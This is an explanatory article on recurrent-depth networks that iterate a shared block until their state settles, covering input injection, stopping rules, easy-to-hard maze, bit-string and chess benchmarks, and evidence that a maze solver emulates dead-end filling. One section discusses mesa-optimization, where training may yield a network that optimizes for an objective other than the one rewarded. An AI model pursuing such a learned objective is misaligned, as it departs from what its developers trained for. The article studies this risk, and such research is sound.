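# Recurrent-depth networks that solve harder problems by iterating longer, and whether they optimize internally

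## Background: applying the same layers until the answer settles

A recurrent-depth network passes its internal state through the same group of layers many times before it gives an answer. Whoever runs the network can choose the number of passes, whereas an ordinary network has a fixed number of layers. Since 2018, researchers have trained recurrent-depth networks on small or easy problems in areas such as logic, mazes and chess, and have found that some of them solve much larger or harder problems when run for more passes. Often the internal state stops changing around the time the correct answer appears. Some language models now use the same design. Revising a state until it stops changing looks much like a search, so these networks are also relevant to the AI safety question of whether training can produce a network that is itself an optimizer and, if so, what it optimizes.

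### From a stack of layers to a loop

A layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a new list. A standard deep network stacks a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. Every input, easy or hard, gets the same amount of computation, and the network can't use extra layers after training because they would have no learned weights.

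The recurrent form has three parts. An encoder turns the problem x into a starting latent state z_0, a long vector of numbers. (Some designs start from zeros or random noise instead.) A recurrent block f, usually a few layers, then updates the vector K times:

z_{k+1} = f(z_k; x), for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1

Finally, a decoder converts the last state, z_K, into the answer. Each application of the block is called an iteration. Older recurrent networks take in a new word or symbol from a sequence at each step, whereas here the input stays the same and each iteration revises the network's representation of it.

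*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) describes a network for bit strings with one encoder layer, a repeated four-layer block and a three-layer decoder. Ten iterations amount to 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 layers of computation, although the network stores weights for only eight. An eleventh iteration brings the depth to 48 without adding weights.

This weight sharing lets K change after training. The block returns a state of the same shape as the one it received, so its output can always go in again, and no weight belongs to a particular iteration. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, prove that a weight-shared network can represent any deep network of the same depth, with width growing only linearly. Training still requires a choice of K. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) distinguishes between using the same K for every training example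 and drawing a new random K for each batch.

A block trained for ten iterations was not penalized during training for what it would do on the fortieth, and many networks get worse when they run past their training depth. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this failure overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. To handle a larger input, such as a bigger maze, the network must also use the same weights at every position, as convolutional layers do.

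The "; x" in the update equation stands for input injection, which means the block receives the original problem again at every iteration. Without it, the problem enters only at the start and must be preserved through every later update. Bansal and colleagues, who call input injection "recall", concatenate the problem with the latent state each time and use an extra layer to return the result to the right size. They reasoned that small errors build up over thousands of iterations, and that a network can correct them if it still has access to the problem. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) point out in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* that if a loop without injection reached the same final state from every starting state, that final state could not depend on the problem, because the problem entered only through the starting state.

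*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) likens input injection to gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a quantity in whichever direction lowers an error and needs the data at every step. Injection does not help everywhere. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) compared several ways of injecting the input with a plain loop at four iterations. Average accuracy changed by between −0.55 and +0.45 points, about as much as it varied between random seeds. Four iterations may be too few for a network to lose information about its input.

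### Fixed points, in numbers

Two rules for updating a single number show what "settling" means. The averaging rule, x → (x + 1)/2, replaces x with the average of x and 1. The counting rule, x → x + 1, adds 1. The table shows the results of applying each rule repeatedly, starting from 9 and from −7.

| Iteration | Averaging, from 9 | Averaging, from −7 | Counting, from 9 | Counting, from −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
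| 0 | 9 | −7 | 9 | −7 |
| 1 | 5 | −3 | 10 | −6 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 11 | −5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 12 | −4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 13 | −3 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 14 | −2 |
| 10 | 1.008 | 0.992 | 19 | 3 |

The averaging rule approaches 1 from above or below. A fixed point is a state that a rule maps to itself, and 1 is the averaging rule's fixed point. The residual is the size of the change in one iteration. Starting from 9, the residuals are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and they keep halving. Under the counting rule, the residual is always 1. This rule has no fixed point, because no number equals itself plus one, so its result depends entirely on the starting number and the number of iterations. Anil and colleagues use these two rules to illustrate path independence, which means ending in the same long-run behavior from every start.

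An attractor is a fixed point that nearby states move toward, and its basin is the set of starting states from which the iteration converges to it. For the averaging rule, the basin of 1 is the whole number line, but basins can be smaller. Squaring a number repeatedly moves 0.5 toward 0 and 2 toward infinity, and the basin of 0 contains only the numbers between −1 and 1. The number 1 is also a fixed point of squaring, but it is not an attractor, because repeated squaring moves 1.01 away from it.

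An iteration can also stay bounded without settling. The rule x → 3.2x(1 − x), started at 0.5, gives 0.8, 0.512, 0.7995 and 0.5129, and then alternates between roughly 0.80 and 0.51 forever. A repeating loop of states like this is called a limit cycle, and its residual never reaches zero.

The averaging rule can also illustrate input injection. If we replace the 1 with a number c, the rule becomes x → (x + c)/2, and x settles at c whatever its starting value. Here c represents the problem, which is used at every step and determines the final answer.

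The same definitions apply to a network, where the state holds thousands of numbers and the residual is the length of the vector f(z; x) − z. If the block is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some fixed proportion, it is guaranteed to have a single fixed point, and every starting state converges to it. In the table, averaging halves the gap between the two runs from 16 to 8 to 4, while counting leaves it at 16. Most trained networks have no such guarantee, so researchers have to test whether they settle.

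Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, use similar arithmetic to explain part of why input injection steadies a loop. They split the update into a matrix A times the old state, a term for the input, and a nonlinear remainder, which they ignore. The linear part settles only if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The corresponding number is 1/2 for the averaging rule and 1 for the counting rule. It is also 1 for a loop without injection, because each layer adds its output to an unchanged copy of the state. Injection with the usual random starting weights brings it below 1. In three existing language models that other researchers had converted to loops, Blayney and colleagues measured 0.45, 0.48 and 0.52 after training. The calculation does not apply to models that rescale the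 state as they loop.

### Early history

In 2016 most networks still did a fixed amount of computation per input. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network learn how many updates to make before answering. One test asked for the parity of up to 64 bits presented all at once. Networks limited to one update got almost 40 percent wrong, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. When networks could choose the number of updates, and the penalty for extra updates was small enough, the average error fell below 5 percent, and the better networks made more updates on longer inputs. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, adapted the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to apply one shared block repeatedly to every position in a text. On short reading puzzles, their network applied the block an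 average of 2.3 times per position when the answer needed one supporting fact and 3.8 times when it needed three, though with wide variation.

NeuroSAT, another 2018 network, could solve larger problems than any in its training when it ran for more iterations. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained it on Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. Training used formulas with 10 to 40 variables and 26 iterations. The network solved under 10 percent of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables at its training depth, and 25 percent when it ran about four times as long. It remained far weaker than conventional solvers. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025), a later study of the same kind of network, reported better results on all its benchmarks when the number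 of iterations increased from 25 to 125.

In 2019, Bai and colleagues observed that weight-shared sequence models tend toward a fixed point as depth grows, with each further layer contributing less. Instead of applying the layer repeatedly, they solved the equation z* = f(z*; x) directly with a standard root-finding method. Implicit differentiation then gives the training gradient from the fixed point alone, without storing the intermediate steps, which cut memory use by up to 88 percent in their language-modeling experiments. These deep equilibrium models need weight sharing and input injection, which the maze-solving work later found necessary for extrapolation. Anil and colleagues were struck by the coincidence, since Bai's group was trying to make gradients easier to compute and the maze-solving work was aimed at generalization.

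### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to run a fixed number of iterations, K, and then decode. It needs no extra components, but someone has to guess how many iterations a problem needs. Schwarzschild and colleagues relaxed this rule by decoding after every iteration and keeping the answer with the highest network confidence.

A second approach is to test for convergence and stop when the residual falls below a threshold. Bai and colleagues also cap the number of iterations, in case the residual never gets that low. The residual can be small even when the state hasn't converged, especially if the test divides the change by the size of the state. Under the counting rule, a run that has reached 1,000 changes by only 0.1 percent per step, so it would pass a relative test. Blayney and colleagues saw a similar effect in untrained looped models without input injection. The state grew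 without limit, so each update became negligible relative to it and its direction appeared to converge.

The decoded answer can also stop changing while the state keeps changing, and for many purposes a stable answer is enough. The language model of Geiping and colleagues can stop once two successive iterations give nearly the same next-word probabilities. *Looped Actor* (2026), which adapts a looped network to reinforcement learning, likewise replaces the relative-residual test of the model it builds on with a check that the output probabilities have stabilized.

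The third option is to learn the stopping rule. In Graves's method, a halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1 after each update, and the loop ends when the running total reaches 0.99. The output is an average over the updates, weighted by those numbers. Without a penalty, such a network would run for as long as the setup allowed, so the training loss includes a penalty on computation time called the ponder cost. The size of this penalty must be set by hand, and Graves found the results quite sensitive to it.

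Learned halting has not clearly outperformed simpler rules. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained small looped transformers on modular arithmetic, some with a learned halting gate and some with a fixed weight on the loss at each iteration. Stopping the ungated networks as soon as a prediction was confident enough often matched or outperformed the gate. The problem seems to arise in training, because a gate also determines how strongly each iteration counts toward the loss and so changes the states it later selects from. When Popescu and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted new gates to them, the quality of those states appeared to matter more than the sophistication of the gate.

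### The question of inner optimization

Training a network is an optimization process in which gradient descent searches for weights that score well on a loss function. The question is whether the resulting procedure is sometimes itself searching for something, which people don't usually suppose.

Two people can find the square root of 1,369 in different ways. One uses the digit-by-digit method. The other tries 35, 36 and 37, squares each, and keeps the one whose square is closest to 1,369. Only the second person generates candidates and scores them against a target, but both stop at 37, so you can't tell from the answer alone which method each person used.

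NeuroSAT shows why one might ask whether looped networks optimize internally. Its training labels recorded only whether each formula had a solution. On a satisfiable formula that it gets right, the network outputs a low-confidence "unsatisfiable" for a number of iterations, then switches abruptly to a confident "satisfiable" and stops changing. It almost never makes this switch on unsatisfiable formulas. Once the network had settled on "satisfiable", Selsam and colleagues could almost always decode a working assignment from its activations, and they concluded that it had learned to search for solutions.

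The vocabulary for this question comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns internal structure, so good results alone don't make a system an optimizer. Their example is a bottle cap, which a person optimized to keep water in a bottle. The cap does this very reliably but runs no search itself.

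When training produces a network that is an optimizer in this sense, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they gloss as "below", and the training process the base optimizer. The base objective, which programmers write, is what training rewards. The mesa-objective is whatever the network itself uses to choose among possibilities, so a network that does no optimizing has none. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, and the network ends up with one that led to good scores in training.

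The objective a network learns can differ from the one it was trained on without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would score the same in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent that seeks red things would navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors. Their two safety concerns follow from this. A network might optimize when nobody intended it to, and it might optimize for something other than what training rewarded.

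Hubinger and colleagues also speculated about where mesa-optimizers would appear, and several of their conditions fit recurrent-depth networks fairly well. Recurrence lets a network store intermediate results and compute for longer. Weight sharing favors compact procedures such as search, since a general method for finding paths takes less space to write down than a list of every turn through one long maze. A penalty on computing time, such as the ponder cost, should instead favor ready-made heuristics. These ideas were conjecture, and they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also conceded that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a given network is one. Rival definitions classify a system by the outcomes it tends to reach instead of by what it represents internally.

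## Networks trained on short bit strings, small mazes and easy chess puzzles

In 2021 Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether a recurrent network trained only on easy problems could solve harder ones by running for longer. They chose three types of problem with adjustable difficulty and answers that can be checked exactly. They released all three as a public benchmark with a Python package in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), and later researchers have mostly used this benchmark.

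### The three tasks

The first task is computing prefix sums. The network receives a string of bits and must output a string of the same length, in which each bit is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. The input 1 0 0 1 0 1 becomes 1 1 1 0 0 1. Longer strings are harder because the last output bit depends on every input bit. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits and tested mainly on strings of 40 and 44.

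In the second task, the network receives a picture of a maze, with the start and goal in red and green, and must mark every pixel on the shortest path between them. Training used 50,000 mazes of size 9×9, and testing used 13×13 mazes.

The third task uses chess puzzles from Lichess, an online chess server. Each puzzle is a mid-game position with a single best next move. The network gives every square a score, and the two highest-scoring squares count as its move. Lichess rates each puzzle as if it were a player, treating each user's attempt as a game between the user and the puzzle. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles, those rated below 1,385, and tested on harder ones. Harder puzzles use the same 8×8 board, and the researchers conceded that ratings set by human players might be a poor measure of how much computation a puzzle needs.

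In all three tasks an answer counts only if it is completely right. One wrong bit or pixel makes it a failure.

### Extra iterations, and too many

The networks are convolutional, so they can take in a string or maze of any size, though each layer processes only a small neighborhood. Schwarzschild and colleagues built them in pairs of equal depth, with one recurrent network that reused a single four-layer block and one feed-forward network that had separate weights for every block. Both kinds were almost always right on new bit strings and mazes of the training size.

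The recurrent networks did better than the feed-forward networks on harder problems. At a depth of 48 layers, they solved 35 percent of 40-bit strings, compared with 23 percent for the feed-forward networks. When the recurrent networks ran for more iterations than in training, their accuracy rose above 90 percent. Depth alone doesn't explain the gain, since feed-forward networks of up to 528 layers never exceeded 53 percent. On mazes, recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 test set, and with five more iterations they solved over 70 percent. The gains on chess puzzles were modest.

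These results depend on keeping the answer from the most confident iteration. This rule doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it hides the fact that further iterations can make a correct answer wrong. In one example, a network trained to solve small mazes in six iterations had marked two candidate routes by the fourth iteration and found the exact path by the seventh. By the ninth, a few pixels had flipped and the answer was wrong again.

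Bansal and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, studied this overthinking in their 2022 paper. Without a rule for picking the best iteration, the plain recurrent networks could solve problems slightly larger than those in training and then lose the solutions completely as the loop kept running. Much larger problems need many more iterations, so a network that fails after a hundred can't solve them.

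### Recall and incremental progress training

Bansal and colleagues write the plain network as

f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x)))

Here f is the whole network, p is the encoder, r is the recurrent block, r^m means m applications of it, and h is the decoder. The problem x appears only once, inside p. Their first remedy, recall, puts it into every iteration:

f_recall(x; m) = h(r_recall^m(p(x), x)), where r_recall(φ, x) = r([φ, x])

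The latent state is φ, and the square brackets stand for joining it with the problem. Joining them requires an extra layer, so each iteration has five layers instead of four.

The second remedy changes the training. A network that is graded only on its output at iteration 30 can learn to arrive at the answer at iteration 30 and pass straight through it. It can also learn behavior that belongs to particular iterations, such as a step that works only on the fifth. Incremental progress training makes both strategies costly. With a maximum of m = 30 iterations, each training step goes as follows:

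1. Draw a random n between 0 and m − 1, and a random k between 1 and m − n. Suppose they come out as 12 and 7.
2. Run the network for 12 iterations without tracking gradients, so that training treats the resulting state as a given starting point.
3. Run 7 more iterations with gradients, decode the answer and compare it with the correct solution. The error is L_progressive.
4. Separately, run all 30 iterations from the beginning with gradients. The error of that answer is L_max_iters.
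5. Adjust the weights to reduce the mixture (1 − α) · L_max_iters + α · L_progressive, where α is a number between 0 and 1.

The block has to improve whatever partial solution it receives, after any number of earlier iterations. If the first 12 iterations have already solved the problem, the loss is lower when the next 7 keep the answer unchanged.

When Bansal and colleagues fixed the starting point n at 0 instead of choosing it randomly, so that only the number of iterations varied, accuracy on 512-bit strings fell from 97 to 90 percent. Networks they trained with a loss that gave later iterations more weight solved none of the 59×59 mazes.

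### What each remedy adds

Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles, with at most 30 iterations. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, at whichever number of test iterations worked best. The chess column covers the 100,000 next-easiest puzzles.

| Network | 48 bits | 512 bits | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
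| Feed-forward | 27.2 | 0 | 38.2 | 0 | 61.2 |
| Plain recurrent | 94.6 | 0 | 85.6 | 0 | 78.8 |
| Progress training only | 97.7 | 11.3 | 86.1 | 0 | 82.3 |
| Recall only | 100.0 | 96.2 | 99.9 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| Both | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 82.7 |

Recall accounts for nearly all of the long-range extrapolation. Networks without it solved no 59×59 mazes, and those with progress training alone reached only 11 percent accuracy on 512-bit strings. The benefit of adding progress training to recall depends on the task. On bit strings, it mainly reduces the number of iterations needed to reach peak accuracy, from about 470 to 240. On large mazes, it raises accuracy by 15 points and makes results far more consistent, reducing the standard error across training runs from 15 points to less than 1. On chess, peak accuracy is almost the same with either method, but only the networks with both stayed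 accurate as they kept iterating. The accuracy of the others declined badly after about 70 iterations.

The best weight α also varied, from 1 for bit strings to 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes. The averages exclude networks that failed to reach 99 percent accuracy on their training data, which was about half of the chess networks and one in five of the maze networks with recall.

With both remedies, a network trained on 9×9 mazes solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201 in about 2,000 iterations. Of the 26 failures, 20 had exactly one wrong pixel out of 166,464. Bansal and colleagues also show a solved 801×801 maze, which took 20,000 iterations, or about 100,000 layers of computation.

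In chess, however, accuracy seemed to hit a ceiling that more iterations did not lift, although both remedies still helped on puzzles ranked much harder. The method has done worse still in at least one other game. In *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Palma, Santos and Dias (2025) put a recall network with progress training into a system modeled on AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing itself. They trained on 5×5 boards and tested on boards of up to 12×12, in a simplified scenario with one unit and one target square. Performance fell as the board grew, extra iterations made no visible difference, and an ordinary residual network did better. Palma and colleagues suspect that solutions to small wargames carry over to large ones less well than solutions to small mazes carry over to large mazes, though they also trained for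 only 1,100 steps, against 700,000 for AlphaZero.

### Disturbing the state

If a network with recall keeps comparing its state with the problem, it should recover when either is altered. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 13×13 mazes by adding random noise to the state after the first iteration and, in another test, overwriting the state with zeros. Networks with recall still solved 96 to 100 percent of the mazes, usually after slightly more iterations than normal, while networks without recall solved none.

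In a third test, the experimenters replaced the state partway through one maze with the state from 50 iterations on a different maze, while the block kept receiving the first maze as input. The networks with recall still solved the first maze at least 97 percent of the time. The experimenters also flipped one input bit after a network had solved a 48-bit string, and the network corrected its answer. Recovery took longer for bits near the start of the string, which affect more of the output.

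In the networks with recall, the state changed less and less with each iteration, while in those without it the changes exploded. This fits a fixed point that depends on the problem and attracts states from far away. But the changes also shrank when Bansal and colleagues fed the networks with recall random noise instead of a maze. The state can settle even when there is no solution to find, so settling is weak evidence that the network has solved anything.

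Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, explains mathematically why recall matters so much. Without recall, a loop that settles can give different answers to different problems only if it has several fixed points and the starting state determines which one it reaches. Labovich proves, under a mild assumption, that these fixed points are isolated and countable for almost all settings of the weights. The loop can then only match each problem to an answer from a list that the weights fixed in advance. Even this matching is hard to learn, because the effect of a small change in the problem shrinks exponentially as the state converges, and the training signal shrinks with it. With recall, the fixed point can move smoothly as the problem changes, just as the averaging rule x → (x + c)/2 settles at a different value for each c.

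The proof applies to loops that run until they settle, so it doesn't rule out a plain network solving a 48-bit string within a few dozen iterations. In Labovich's experiments, small looped transformers without recall scored zero on 512-bit strings in every configuration, but had some success on Sudoku and chess, where problems are the same size in training and testing. Recall wasn't sufficient on its own, as rescaling the state after each iteration added 13 points to the best result on Sudoku and 4.5 on chess. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) removed repeated injection from another recurrent puzzle solver and saw an extreme version of the failure, in which training produced a block that returned its state unchanged.

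### Limiting how far one iteration can stretch the state

Networks with recall tend to settle, but their design doesn't guarantee it. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) trained 30 small networks of this kind on prefix sums and found that the spectral norm of each layer in the block, the largest factor by which the layer's weights can lengthen a vector, was typically above 1. A state that grows a little at each iteration may cause no trouble over 30 iterations but overflow the computer's number format over several hundred.

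Their remedy is to make the block a contraction. For any two states φ and φ′ and the same problem x, they require

‖r(φ, x) − r(φ′, x)‖ ≤ K ‖φ − φ′‖, with K < 1

The number K is called a Lipschitz constant. A contraction has exactly one fixed point and reaches it from every starting state. To enforce the limit, Bear and colleagues divide the weights of each convolution that acts on the state by its approximate spectral norm. The layer that brings in the problem needs no limit because it adds the same amount to both states, which leaves their difference unchanged. A normal shortcut around a layer adds the layer's output B(φ) to an unchanged copy of φ, which can stretch differences by a factor of more than 1 even if B alone cannot. They therefore replace the sum with a weighted average, (1 − γ)φ + γB(φ), where the network learns γ between 0 and 1.

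They also deliberately kept K close to 1. Each convolution passes information only to neighboring positions, so a block that contracted quickly could settle before information from one end of a maze reached the other.

The clearest gain was in reliability. With 32 channels per layer, rather than the 400 Bansal and colleagues used, 28 of 30 constrained networks got above 90 percent accuracy on 512-bit strings. Only 2 of 30 unconstrained recall networks of the same width did. The constraint may not explain all of the gain, because the new design also changed the activation function and added normalization and bias terms. The new activation function seemed to help the old design too. But Bear and colleagues found that such changes often made the network fail completely unless they also controlled K.

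The maze experiments used 17×17 mazes for training and 33×33 mazes for testing, because constrained networks trained on 9×9 mazes often learned trivial solutions that did not work on larger ones. On chess, the constraint guaranteed that the network would settle on a move but not that the move would be right, and accuracy stopped at about the same ceiling as without it.

The added stability let the researchers try the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. The training loss was the length of the tour, and the network never saw an example of a good one. Trained on 15 cities and tested on 30 with symmetric random distances, it produced tours with an average length of 6.0, compared with 15.0 for random tours and 3.5 for always going to the nearest unvisited city. The network had learned something about short tours, but it needed a specially built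 output stage to produce valid ones.

### Training against the many wrong answers

A larger maze still has one correct path but far more marked-up grids that are nearly correct. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training handles this imbalance badly because it compares each output with a single exact solution and gives little guidance on staying near that solution over many iterations. Their method changes the training signal but not the recurrent network itself.

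First they soften the target, which usually puts all the probability for a pixel on one class. They add a little random noise and rescale, so the correct class still has the highest value but the target varies between training steps. Then they train a second network, the critic, which takes the problem and a candidate solution as input and learns to score softened correct solutions above the solver's outputs. The solver trains on the usual error plus a term that rewards a high score from the critic. They discard the critic after training, so running the solver takes no extra compute. On chess, it made training take 1.8 times as long.

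The method, which they call distributional adversarial recurrent training, helped most on mazes. All their networks had recall and trained on 9×9 mazes. Ordinary training reached 99.9 percent accuracy on 13×13 mazes. On 31×31 mazes, it averaged 74 percent and varied widely between runs, while the new method reached 99.9 percent. The 74 percent figure looks like the average of only two training runs, one near 48 percent and one near 100. The baseline was also weak. Adding progress training raised it only to 75 percent, whereas Bansal and colleagues had reached 97 percent on much larger mazes using recall, progress training and a deeper block. The new method clearly helped a small network that trained unreliably, but it's less clear how much it would improve a good one.

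Both parts of the method seem necessary on mazes. Softened targets without a critic gave 60 percent, with an even larger spread. Label smoothing, a much simpler technique that moves a fixed share of the probability to the wrong classes, gave a surprising 98 percent on mazes but did not prevent overthinking on chess.

Chess shows how different the two problems are. These networks trained on the easiest 500,000 puzzles.

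| Training method | Peak accuracy (%) | Accuracy at iteration 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.8 | 0.9 |
| Progress training | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Critic and softened targets | 84.8 | 11.1 |
| All combined | 83.6 | 83.5 |

In a sample of 512 puzzles, the ordinary network found the right move at some iteration in 85 percent of cases but had always lost it by the end. The critic raised the peak by four percentage points but did little to prevent this loss. Progress training prevented it almost completely, and adding the critic to progress training changed the final accuracy by less than the variation between runs.

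Tran and colleagues also applied the method to a small recursive Sudoku network, which they trained on grids with 20 percent of the cells hidden. On grids with half the cells hidden, accuracy rose from about 32 to 38 percent. They attribute the remaining failures on Sudoku and chess to the networks repeatedly refining a prediction without an explicit mechanism for checking a candidate answer or backing out of a wrong one. Better training signals may not supply such a mechanism.

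## What one maze-solving network learned

A network that solves 201×201 mazes after training on 9×9 mazes has presumably learned some general method, but its accuracy doesn't reveal which one. Early tests changed only the size of the maze. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues changed other properties too in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024, revised 2025), and compared the networks' wrong answers with those of a textbook algorithm. They tested two published networks with about 780,000 weights each. DT-Net is the maze solver from Bansal and colleagues, trained with recall and progress training. PI-Net, from Anil and colleagues, is a deep equilibrium model, so it solves directly for a fixed point.

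### Filling dead ends

The textbook algorithm, dead-end filling, removes everything that can't be on the path. A dead end is an open square with only one open neighbor. The algorithm blocks every dead end except the start and the goal, then blocks any new dead ends this creates, and continues until none are left. In this drawing, # is a wall, S is the start, G is the goal and x is a square the algorithm has blocked.

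```
At first      After 3 rounds   After 6 rounds
#########     #########        #########
#S......#     #S.....x#        #S....xx#
###.#.#.#     ###.#.#x#        ###x#.#x#
#...#.#.#     #x..#.#x#        #xxx#.#x#
#.#.#.###     #x#x#.###        #x#x#.###
#.#.#..G#     #x#x#..G#        #x#x#..G#
#########     #########        #########
```

The branch on the left forks into a short arm and a long one. The algorithm finishes blocking the short arm in round 2 and the long arm in round 4. The square at the fork becomes a dead end only after both arms are blocked, so the algorithm blocks it in round 5 and the square above it in round 6. The remaining open squares are the path. Further rounds change nothing, so the finished grid is a fixed point of the rule.

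The rule suits a recurrent convolutional network. Whether to block a square depends only on its immediate neighbors, so a small convolutional block can apply the rule everywhere at once. Larger mazes tend to have longer wrong branches, so they usually need more rounds. The algorithm never measures or compares routes.

This works because the maze has no loops, so there is exactly one route between any two squares. Removing the wall between the two open squares in the bottom left corner would join the arms of the fork into a ring with no dead ends. The algorithm would block the passage on the right in four rounds and then stop, leaving the ring open even though it leads nowhere. If a loop lies on the route, both ways around it stay open, even when one is longer.

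### Changing the test mazes

Both networks were trained on 9×9 mazes that had no loops and always started at a dead end. Knutson and colleagues first repeated the size test, with 100 mazes at each size from 9×9 to 99×99. After 3,000 iterations, DT-Net had solved all of them. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but did worse above 59×59, and its scores were the same after 1,000 iterations as after 3,000.

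PI-Net's results also depended heavily on the limit on how many earlier steps its root-finding method can use. With the limit at 40, which appears to have been the original value, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised it to 1,000, which required more memory.

They then allowed the start square to have several open neighbors. These mazes still had no loops, so dead-end filling would solve every one. On 9×9 mazes, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. More iterations did not fix the failures, which were about as common in large mazes as in small ones. Accuracy fell as the number of open neighbors rose. Many mistakes were at or next to the start square, but some outputs were missing large parts of the path.

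To add loops, the researchers generated an ordinary maze and then removed each remaining wall with a fixed probability, which they call percolation. Each removed wall creates a loop. They counted any shortest path as correct, even if it differed from the answer key. Accuracy still dropped quickly for both networks as percolation rose. Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations made no difference, and its outputs still contained the loops, which dead-end filling would also leave in place.

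That resemblance led Knutson and colleagues to run dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values, all with the start at a dead end. DT-Net's output matched the algorithm's in 98.8 percent of cases. The evidence comes from the mazes with loops, where DT-Net produced the same wrong picture as the algorithm. A maze without loops has only one correct answer, so a match there shows only that both were right. Some of the matches on mazes with loops are weaker evidence than others, because a maze with nearly all its walls gone has few or no dead ends, and a network could match the algorithm by copying the open squares.

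PI-Net had a low rate of exact matches. Its outputs usually looked like those of dead-end filling, but in large mazes or mazes with many loops, they were missing some stretches of open squares. Knutson and colleagues think it learned a less accurate version of the same method.

### The steps in between

Knutson and colleagues say only that DT-Net "emulates" dead-end filling, because a network can give the same answers as an algorithm without following the same steps. They point to some evidence in *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms*, a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, that DT-Net's intermediate states also follow the algorithm's.

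*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work done in 2023 at the AI safety organization FAR AI, describes such steps in detail. Its author trained the network of Bansal and colleagues on 9×9 mazes, ran it on a 33×33 maze and plotted its output after each of 40 iterations. The network seemed to mark dead ends as negative and the start and goal as positive, then spread both marks along the corridors. At a junction, spreading paused until marks had arrived from all but one of the corridors. The junction then became positive if one of those marks was positive, and negative if all were negative. The author learned only afterwards that this method was already known as dead-end filling. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* also reports that a recurrent network seemed to solve loop-free mazes by "back-filling" from dead ends.

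The FAR AI account is based on one maze and on plots read by eye, so it is suggestive at best. It could explain why DT-Net has trouble with unusual starts. If the network learned to spread a positive mark along the single corridor leaving the start, a start with three corridors would be unlike anything in its training. However, Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in which of these mazes DT-Net failed to solve.

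The post came out of a search for networks that plan, as examples of mesa-optimizers. It calls this network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any start to any goal, but says its range of goals is too narrow for researchers to learn much from it about more capable systems. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the network may not be an optimizer even technically, because dead-end filling does not score routes.

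### Correct answers from a state that never settles

Bansal and colleagues suggested that their networks succeed because the state converges to a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues tested this on 100 mazes at each of several sizes, with no loops and with the start at a dead end. They ran each network for 3,400 iterations and kept the last 400 states, by which time the network should have reached its long-run behavior.

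Each state is a point in a space with a very large number of dimensions, so nobody can simply look at the path it traces. The researchers used topological data analysis, which describes the shape of a cloud of points by counting its pieces and holes:

1. Choose a small distance and link every pair of points closer together than that.
2. Count the separate pieces, B₀, and the loops that surround a hole, B₁.
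3. Increase the distance gradually and repeat. At zero, every distinct point is its own piece, and at a large enough distance they all merge into one.
4. Keep only the pieces and holes that persist over a wide range of distances, since the others are probably accidents of spacing.

A state that has reached a fixed point leaves a single clump, so B₀ = 1 and B₁ = 0. In what Knutson and colleagues call a two-point cycle, the state jumps back and forth between two points and leaves two clumps, so B₀ = 2 and B₁ = 0. In a two-loop cycle, the state alternates between two separate rings, so B₀ = 2 and B₁ = 2. The table shows how many of the 100 runs of DT-Net at each size ended in each pattern.

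| Maze size | Fixed point | Two-point cycle | Two-loop cycle | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 15 | 79 | 0 | 6 |
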